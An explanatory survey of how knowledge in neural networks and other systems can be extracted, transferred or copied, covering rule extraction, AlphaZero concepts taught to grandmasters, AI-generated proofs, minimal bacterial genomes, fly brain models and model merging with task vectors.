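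*Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2024) describes CReEPy, a program that extracts rules from any kind of predictor with numerical inputs and lets the user choose how much fidelity to give up for shorter rules. CReEPy replaces the correct answers in a data set with the predictor's answers, groups the cases into clusters and approximates each cluster with a box. Each box becomes a rule in Prolog, a programming language based on logic, so other programs can run the rules directly. The boxes are nested and the rules run from the innermost outwards, which keeps the rules short because each one applies only if the earlier ones did not.

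The user sets how much error to tolerate and how often the program may subdivide the data. By default, each rule has a condition for every input, so 30 inputs give 30 conditions per rule. CReEPy can drop the less relevant conditions, but the rule then covers more cases than the box it came from. Sabbatini and Calegari judge readability by the number of rules and conditions. That is a reasonable stand-in, but ten short rules could still be useless to a doctor if they combine measurements in ways that make no medical sense.

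### Formulas

The boundary that takes 100 boxes to imitate is very short as a formula: y < x. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, designed networks from which they could extract formulas like this. They trained the networks to predict the motion of simulated particles. One part of the network takes the properties of two particles, i and j, and outputs a list of numbers called a message, m(i, j). Another part adds up the messages for each particle and predicts its acceleration:

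acceleration of i = g(properties of i, Σ m(i, j)), summed over the other particles j

Newton's mechanics has the same form, with forces in place of messages. But if each message can contain 100 numbers, the network can spread the information about a force over them in countless ways. Cranmer and colleagues restricted the messages, either by allowing only as many numbers as there are dimensions of space or by penalising large values so that most of the numbers fell to nearly zero. In two dimensions, the two numbers that remain should then be simple mixtures of the force's two components, for example

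m₁ = αFₓ + βF_y + γ

where α, β and γ are constants. The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for ones that are both short and accurate, to fit equations to the messages. Searching for the force between two particles is much easier than searching for one formula that predicts the motion of all of them.

The method recovered known laws that the researchers had programmed into simulations, including those for springs and for forces that weaken with the square of the distance. When they applied it to a simulation of dark matter, they found a new formula that uses the mass of nearby structures to predict how concentrated the dark matter is. On data unlike the training examples, the formula was more accurate than the network it came from.

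That is a good reason to extract a formula even if the network already works well. But the method relied on restricting the network with a sound guess about the form of the answer, that influences act between pairs and add up. It is much less clear where to put such a restriction in a network that writes essays.

### Chess concepts taught by example

Chess players learn from computers mostly by looking at the moves a program prefers and trying to work out why. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reported that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, represents many human chess concepts, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players don't use and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

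AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it rejected. They assumed that the concept behind a choice corresponds to a direction v in the activations of one layer. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into a preferred and a rejected line, they looked for the v that

minimises ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every t

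The first part, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, favours directions with few nonzero numbers. The second requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one at every step. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 1) in the rejected one, v = (1, 0) meets the condition and gives the second number no weight. A list of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one.

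Many of the directions found this way represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position. To favour advanced concepts, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn. For each concept, they took a version that chose the final version's move in less than 20% of the example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the others. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

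A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining v from the main directions in the activations for AlphaZero's games, then from those for human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original concepts. A concept that passes is probably rare in human games, but players might know it and seldom use it.

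The method gives a direction, not a verbal description, so the researchers taught the concepts through puzzles. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers did not score the study phase, because the players could see the solutions.

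| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

The published table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of six points and the preprint's figure of 44% both fit 7 of 16.

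In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to its natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could drive it back to e3 with a pawn. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

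Another concept involved accepting the loss of material to gain space. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the study phase, but in a later puzzle rejected the right pawn move because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues concluded that the player had not learned this concept. They also noticed that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose another, so the scores may understate what the players learned.

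Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, eight rises and two falls with that average mean the ordinary standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 times its standard error, rather than the seven times implied by the reported figure. One player also accounts for five of the 11 extra puzzles solved.

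A larger problem is the lack of a control group. The players may have learned that the answers to these puzzles tend to be strange, and looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely search for unusual ideas. A second group could have studied equally surprising AlphaZero positions that did not involve the concepts, then taken the same final test. The researchers made a similar comparison with the AI student. It learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random AlphaZero positions, but the examples also made it better at random positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may likewise have been general. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

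### A gap in a protein database

Biologists can sometimes check a network's knowledge against evidence that played no part in training it. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a model that learns from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. Proteins that strongly activated this feature generally had the pattern marked in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, but one protein lacked the label. A second database, InterPro, did record the pattern in that protein, so the feature had probably revealed an omission in Swiss-Prot.

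Biologists could check this small discovery easily, partly because it concerned a pattern they already had a name for and knew where to look for. AlphaZero's concepts had no names, so researchers could judge whether players had learned them only by the players' results.

### Proofs that people can check but not yet understand

A network can also produce the usable statement itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI models, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one determines the other's. It is roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation will do (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, 2026). For example, if the variables can take enough values, it is NP-hard to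 distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most 1% can.

The proof comes with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Anyone can run this check without understanding the proof or having access to the model that found it. But they have to read the formal statement of the theorem to make sure it means what they think it means. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one have failed.

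So the result transfers completely, and computer scientists can now rely on the theorem when they decide which approximation methods are worth looking for. But the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the 372 proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it cites earlier work without explaining why known impossibility results don't rule out using it. She had to ask an OpenAI model for a reasonable statement of what one central component does, and the model assembled it from claims scattered across the paper. The proof relies on a new recursive construction that she called "some alien craziness".

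Some of the difficulty is just bad writing. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes a report that Claude produced a better-written version on request. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that followed in November will probably take longer to absorb. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, so a text that only a machine can follow doesn't qualify. This definition seems too strict, since a checked derivation does establish that the theorem is true, but they are right that mathematicians usually want more from a proof.

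A proof also doesn't explain how the system found it. The finished argument leaves out the failed attempts and the reasons for trying one construction before another. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* supplied a model's narration of its thinking with each Lean certificate. Willison (2026) points out that the model reconstructed these accounts afterwards from reasoning that OpenAI has not published. Lean can check the proofs but not the narrations. A narration might help a mathematician even if it is inaccurate, but it is weak evidence about how the model works.

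People seem more likely to find the next result themselves when they can absorb more of the proof. Another Quanta Magazine (2026) article reports that an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 with ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* describes a further counterexample, directly inspired by the model's, that people constructed almost entirely by themselves. They had learned something they could use on a new problem, as the grandmasters were supposed to do with new puzzles.

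It is too early to know whether the Unique Games proof will be as instructive. Moshkovitz suspects that another proof may exist, based on a construction she considers more natural, called the half-space code. If someone finds that proof after studying the AI's, it will be hard to tell how much they learned from the AI's proof and how much it helped just to know that the conjecture was true.

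## Copying a whole system without knowing how it works

A company can duplicate the model that proved the Unique Games Conjecture by copying a file, without understanding the proof or the model.

### Copying a file of weights

A digital network's weights, architecture and code determine what it does, so anyone who copies all three gets the same network. The digit-reading network with 26,506 weights takes up about 100 kilobytes at four bytes per weight. A copy will misread the same 3.3% of test images as the original and will be just as hard to explain. Comparing the two can't reveal a hidden flaw, because both have it. They stay alike until someone trains one of them further or merges it with another model.

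In practice, two runs of the same file can differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves the total at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware and the workload.

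These differences are tiny, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that they can change which token a language model chooses when the top candidates are nearly tied. The rest of the text may then differ too, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), this can happen even with a fixed random seed and at temperature zero, where a model always picks the highest-scoring token. More precise arithmetic makes the differences smaller but can't guarantee identical results. The original varies in the same way when it runs on another machine, so this is a poor reason to call the copy imperfect.

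### Knowledge that dies with its hardware

Chip designers made exact copying possible. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) describes the instruction set, a standard list of operations that different chips carry out with the same results. Programmers write programs using these operations and can ignore the rest of the chip, including the exact delays in its wires.

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton called this kind of computation immortal, because the knowledge in the weights survives the loss of any one machine. He contrasted it with "mortal computation", in which a system learns to use the peculiarities of a single physical device. The learned values work only on that device, so the ability "dies with the hardware". Thompson's tone circuit is nearly an example of mortal computation. Brains are a clearer example, since one person's synapse strengths would be useless in another person's head,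 where the neurons connect differently.

Engineers might accept that a system's knowledge is lost when its hardware fails, because analogue hardware could use much less energy. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) proposes a learning method that might suit such hardware. But engineers could copy the knowledge only by training a new device to match the old one's answers. The new device would use its own peculiarities to do this, and the match would be approximate.

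Someone copying a system doesn't need to know how it works, but does need to know which of its details matter. For a network in software, those details are the weights, architecture and code. The attempts to rebuild the tone circuit failed because they followed a logic diagram that left out something physical. There is no standard for which details of a living thing can be ignored, so biologists have to find out by experiment.

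### A living cell with 149 unexplained genes

In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported that they had copied the genome of the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* almost exactly, building the DNA from chemicals. They put the copy into a cell of a related species, which lost its own genome and reproduced using the new one. The recipient supplied the rest of the cell, so they didn't have to build it. At one stage, a single wrong letter in more than a million had stopped the copy from working.

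This copy, called JCVI-syn1.0, has 901 genes. In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) tried to remove every gene the cell didn't need in a rich growth medium. They built each new genome in eight segments so they could test a segment by combining it with the other seven from syn1.0.

| Genome | Size in thousands of DNA letters | Result |
|---|---|---|
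| syn1.0 | 1,079 | Cells double every 60 minutes |
| First reduced design | 483 | No living cells; only one segment worked by itself |
| Second reduced design | 544 | No living cells, though every segment worked by itself |
| syn2.0 | 576 | Cells double every 92 minutes |
| syn3.0 | 531 | Cells double every 180 minutes |

The first design relied on published knowledge of molecular biology and limited data on which genes the cell could lose. Hutchison and colleagues then tested the genes more thoroughly. They disrupted genes by inserting a short piece of DNA at random places in the genome, and let the surviving bacteria compete for more than 40 generations. They classed 240 genes as essential, 229 as needed for healthy growth, and 432 as apparently dispensable.

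The second design still failed, largely because some genes back each other up. If two genes do the same vital job, disrupting either one does no harm, so both look dispensable, but a cell that loses both dies. The researchers identified 26 genes that might need to go back in. Further changes produced syn2.0, and another round of removals produced syn3.0, which has 473 genes.

The researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of those genes, or 31%. For 84 they knew the general type of protein, such as a transporter for an unknown substance, and for the other 65 they knew essentially nothing. The first design had left out 111 of the genes in syn3.0. Gene order mattered very little. When they rearranged about an eighth of the genome to put genes with related jobs together, the cells grew about as fast as before.

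The minimal cell is good evidence that people can copy a system without being able to explain how it works. Hutchison and colleagues disrupted genes to find out which ones to keep, and this worked equally well for genes that nobody understood. But bacteria grow quickly and little is lost when a design fails, which would not be true of most systems that people might want to copy. The researchers also selected mainly for growth. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports that cells with syn3.0 formed long filaments and large bubbles, and that using another version of one genome segment corrected this.

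Biologists have since proposed functions for several dozen of the unexplained genes, including removing toxic by-products and damaged proteins. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues examined 56 proteins that still had no known function in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026). They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found informative similarities for 16. Some of the 16 probably carry substances across the cell membrane. Others resemble toxins, antitoxins and parts of bacterial immune systems, which is odd in a cell that grows without parasites.

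One of these proteins looks like an antitoxin, but the minimal genome no longer contains the gene for the matching toxin. Disrupting the antitoxin gene still slows growth, so the protein may have a second job. Some of these genes, though, may seem important only because disrupting them disturbs neighbouring genes. Similarity to known proteins can't settle these questions. Several of the proteins, for example, resemble enzymes but lack the parts they would need to work as enzymes. Mushegian and colleagues say that experiments are still needed.

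### Copying a brain from its parts

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means running a copy of a brain on a computer. They argued that this would require a detailed record of the brain's parts and connections, and rules for how each kind of part responds to its neighbours, but not a theory of how the whole brain thinks. The economist Robin Hanson has made the same argument since the 1990s. He compares emulation to moving an old program to a new computer by imitating the old machine's instructions, which works even if nobody understands the program.

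The simulated 6502 processor is a successful example because it runs *Donkey Kong* using only rules for how transistors switch one another. But transistors are standard parts with well-known behaviour, whereas neurons vary widely.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, and an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would have the memory, or report that it was missing.

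The main objection is that a connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system, leaves out facts that an emulation needs. Researchers usually make one by slicing a preserved brain very thinly and photographing the slices with an electron microscope. The images show which neurons connect, but very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly neurons respond. They also don't show the chemicals that spread between neurons outside the synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom's argument allows for such details, since the rules for the parts can include them. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that which details are necessary is a central unresolved question.

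### What the fly's wiring predicts

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much a connectome can predict by itself. They modelled 127,400 neurons in the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 50 million synapses. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

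dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

A neuron fires when v rises 7 millivolts above its resting value, v_rest. It then raises or lowers g in each neuron it connects to by 0.275 millivolts per synapse, depending on whether its chemical messenger excites or inhibits. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. The researchers took the other values from earlier work and adjusted only the 0.275 millivolts.

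When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The proboscis lifted for 10 of the 11 types that the model had predicted would lift it, and for four of the 95 that it had predicted would not. The model was right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right for 87%. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

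One of the correct predictions was surprising because earlier work had suggested that a certain group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would instead suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both parts of the prediction.

The model's mistakes are informative too. Its neurons are silent until activated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore can't reproduce feeding triggered by one inhibitory neuron switching off another, which may be how a type of neuron called Phantom works. Another type, Usnea, may depend on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model leaves out. The model also omits electrical junctions between neurons and internal states such as hunger, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its exact firing rates to be accurate.

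In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) filled in some of the missing facts by training a model. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with wiring taken from the fly. The wiring didn't determine 734 other numbers, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. They used gradient descent to find values for these that let the model detect motion in videos, without any recordings of neural activity.

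They trained 50 models and compared the models' predictions with findings from 26 earlier studies. The median prediction was correct for all 32 types of neuron known to prefer either brightening or dimming. But the same wiring and task allowed wrong solutions. A type called T4c responds to upward motion in real flies. It did the same in one group of models, but responded to downward motion in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The correct group was only slightly better at the task, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 and 5.357. Measuring T4c in a real fly would identify the correct group, which also made correct predictions for two of the neuron types that feed into T4c.

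This method requires more understanding than Sandberg and Bostrom argue is necessary, because the researchers had to know that the circuit detects motion. Untrained models with the right wiring and random values for the unknown numbers still predicted preferences for brightening or dimming well, but predicted direction poorly.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tried the method on artificial networks that read handwritten digits, where they could check every neuron. When they knew only which neurons were connected, the typical correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 in networks with 10% of possible connections, but 0.38 in networks with 80%. When they also had estimates of the connection strengths, the typical correlation was above 0.9 in every case. A wiring diagram without strengths may therefore be much less useful for a densely connected circuit.

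### Why the worm has not settled the matter

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons why nobody has yet produced a faithful emulation. Many of the worm's neurons seem to send signals that vary smoothly in strength, rather than spikes. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few, so modellers have to borrow values from other species or fit them to data. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides. When researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, the results often differed from what the wiring suggested, because some signals travel outside the synapses.

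The wiring itself is somewhat uncertain, because the 1986 diagram combined parts of several worms, and as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

OpenWorm, a project started in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl, but its body doesn't yet send information back to its nervous system. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes this feedback, and its simulated worm moves in a zigzag. The model has 136 neurons, and its builders adjusted the connections between them until the activity resembled recordings from real worms, so its success doesn't show that the wiring alone determines the behaviour.

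Four decades of work on the worm are strong evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough to copy a nervous system. They are weaker evidence against Sandberg and Bostrom's argument, which requires detailed models of the worm's neurons that nobody has had. The fly model succeeded with much simpler simulated neurons, which suggests that the level of detail needed depends on the animal and on what the copy has to do.

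### A fly with a body, and larger brains

In 2026 Eon Systems connected a brain model based on Shiu and colleagues' work to a simulated fly body. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* includes the company's statement, which reports that the model's own activity drove several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* repeats the company's description of the model as a complete emulation. That description seems too generous if the new version still omits neuropeptides and electrical junctions, as the original did. The company also gives the model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the figure for the light experiment, but the figure for all the tests was 91%.

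Copying a mammal's brain is much further off. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers had not recorded more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once in any animal, even one as small as the worm. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such a model may be closer to an imitation than to a copy assembled from parts.

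Smaller brains offer a better chance of finding out which details matter, because researchers can record a brain's activity and then map the same brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a preliminary dataset of this kind from a larval zebrafish, which has roughly 100,000 neurons. Researchers can use it to build a model from the fish's wiring, compare the model's activity with the recorded activity of the same neurons, and add missing details one at a time to see which ones improve the match.

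## Moving parts of one system into another

Copying a whole system keeps its parts together, but moving one part into another system separates it from the parts it developed with. It will work there only if the parts around it supply the inputs it needs and can use its outputs.

### Fine-tuning a trained network

Fine-tuning, the usual way to reuse a neural network, avoids this problem by leaving the parts where they are. An engineer takes a trained model and continues training it on a new task. A hospital with only a few thousand labelled X-rays might start with a network that already recognises everyday objects. The early layers of such a network mostly detect edges, curves and textures, which X-rays also contain. The engineer can therefore freeze those layers and train only the later ones, which are more specialised for the original task.

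Fine-tuning can make a network worse at tasks it could already do. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, separately on eight tasks such as reading traffic signs. Average accuracy on the new tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. A larger version of CLIP reached 94.0% on the new tasks and lost only 2.9 percentage points on ImageNet.

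### Stitching two networks together

Stitching is a harder test because it joins layers that have never worked together. Researchers take the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, freeze both, and train a linear map to connect them:

output = B_late(M · A_early(x) + c)

Training adjusts only the matrix M and the constants c. The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to do the task itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus B's error. If B gets 5% of images wrong and the stitched network gets 6% wrong, the penalty is one percentage point.

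A low penalty shows that A's activations contain the information B's last layers need, in a form that a linear map can convert. The two networks may still represent images differently. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small image networks together at mismatched depths. The combined network could be highly accurate even when a layer of A fed a much earlier layer of B.

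A's late layers may already have mostly identified a cat, so the map only has to produce some input that makes B output "cat". That input could be very different from B's usual activations for cats. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that something like this happens. Comparing the converted activations with those B produces for the same pictures would be a more direct test. A high penalty is also ambiguous, because the information might be present in a form that a linear map can't convert.

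### Identical networks that average to nothing

Merging combines the weights of whole networks, usually by averaging them, into one network of the same size. This can fail completely even if the networks compute exactly the same thing. Take a network that returns its input unchanged by using two hidden units:

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

If x is 3, the first unit outputs 3 and the second outputs 0. If x is −2, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 2, which the network subtracts. Here are its weights, the weights after swapping the two units, and the average of the two versions:

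| Network | Input weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The swap doesn't affect the output, because a sum is the same in any order. But the averaged network returns zero for every input.

This freedom to reorder units, called permutation symmetry, exists in every hidden layer. The digit-reading network has two layers of 32 units, so about 7 × 10⁷⁰ arrangements of its weights compute the same function. Two training runs that start from different random weights are very unlikely to reach matching arrangements.

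Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reorder the units of one network to match the other before averaging. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, the weights and constants of a layer and the weights of the next layer become

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The last change matches the next layer's inputs to the new order of the units. In the small example, matching pairs the units with input weight 1 with each other, and does the same for the units with input weight −1, so averaging the networks gives the original network.

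Ainsworth and colleagues tested three ways to find a good order. One pairs units that respond similarly to the same data. Another makes the two lists of weights as similar as possible and needs no data. Finding the best order this way is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so the program improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes seconds to minutes. The third learns the order by gradient descent, which works slightly better but takes far more computing.

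They judged the results by moving the weights in a straight line from one network to the other and measuring how far the loss rose above the average of the two networks' losses. This rise, called the barrier, disappeared after matching for networks that read handwritten digits. It also disappeared for ResNet image networks trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, but only if the networks were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, matching reduced the barrier by 67%.

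Permutations therefore account for only part of the difference between separately trained networks. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training did not produce them. To merge more than two networks, their method matches each network to the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network. The paper proposes merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on.

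### Task vectors

Models fine-tuned from the same base can usually be merged without first matching their units. Their units start in the same order, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a given unit still does much the same job in each model. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the merged model's activations are roughly a combination of the original models' activations, so its later layers receive a mixture of signals they can already handle. A common base is not always enough, though, because fine-tuned copies of BERT can end up in separate loss basins.

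Ilharco and colleagues describe what fine-tuning adds as a task vector, the list of changes it makes to the weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

They then add it to another model with the same architecture:

θ_new = θ + λτ

where λ sets the strength. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 after training on maths and 0.47 after training on code. The two changes are +0.06 and −0.03, so adding both at full strength gives 0.53.

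A single CLIP model with the task vectors for two of the eight tasks kept, on average, 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy. The best model with all eight vectors kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which probably helps to explain why they interfered so little.

Subtracting a task vector removes an ability. In the larger CLIP model, average accuracy on the unwanted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Ilharco and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which they could do without knowing which weights store toxicity. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect, so the direction of the change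 matters.

### Small gains and sudden collapses

Developers now routinely merge models, including when they build commercial ones, but the gains can be small. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on 16 benchmarks, using four open language models and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. Only about a quarter of the fine-tuned versions scored higher than their base model. Merging all 12 versions of a model by simple task arithmetic raised the average score by about one percentage point, and for three of the four models the merged model beat the best single version.

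Most of the newer methods, which try to reduce interference between task vectors, did worse than task arithmetic. Two got worse as the number of models increased. The newer methods may work better on specialist models with clearly separate tasks than on a random selection of public models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that merged models keep their abilities most reliably when their tasks are related.

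*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges of models with a common base. Fifteen did no harm, but seven scored far below the base model. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks for some of the merges.

| Merged models | Base model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning and instruction-following | 59.3 | 62.6 |
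| Mistral-7B, maths and code | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and code | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths and finance | 68.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code and its own instruction-tuned version | 68.1 | 39.3 |

The Qwen maths and code models solved 84.4% and 81.8% of a set of school maths problems. Their merger solved 22.0%.

Lee and colleagues tried to predict such collapses by measuring how much the task vectors disagree. If t₁ … t_K are the changes that K models make to one weight, the interference there is their variance:

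I = (average of the tᵢ²) − (average of the tᵢ)²

Two changes of +0.06 don't interfere, whereas +0.06 and −0.06 cancel completely. A score calculated from the average interference identified five of the seven collapses, with no false alarms. It also correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 merges before anyone had tested them.

One of the two it missed was the merge of the coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. These models had changed in almost the same way, so they hardly disagreed. But the standard recipe halves the average change, which put the merged model about halfway between the base and the coding model, where it apparently performed badly. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough for a merge to work if both have moved far from their base.

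Another experiment shows that further training can make two copies of a model incompatible. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a small Qwen model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, merging them was still harmless. The researchers then trained both for up to another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Both models improved in their own fields, but the merged model scored 20.3 points below the base model.

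Most of the proposed repair's recovery seems to come from barely changing the base model. The repair averages the task vectors, then removes or shrinks changes that are small compared with the interference. This raised the Qwen maths and code merger from 49.5 to 67.8, almost the base model's 68.0. But the repaired change was only 2.2% as large as the plain average, and scaling the plain average down to that size gave 68.1. The repaired model did solve somewhat more problems than the base on one programming test, 65.9% compared with 62.8%. On hard maths problems it solved 30.2%, while the maths specialist solved 53.6%.

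### Translating without a dictionary

Networks with no common base can still be compatible in a weaker sense. Search engines often use embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Two models' embeddings of the same sentence usually look unrelated, but an engineer could easily train a translator between them using enough sentences embedded by both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator without any sentences embedded by both.

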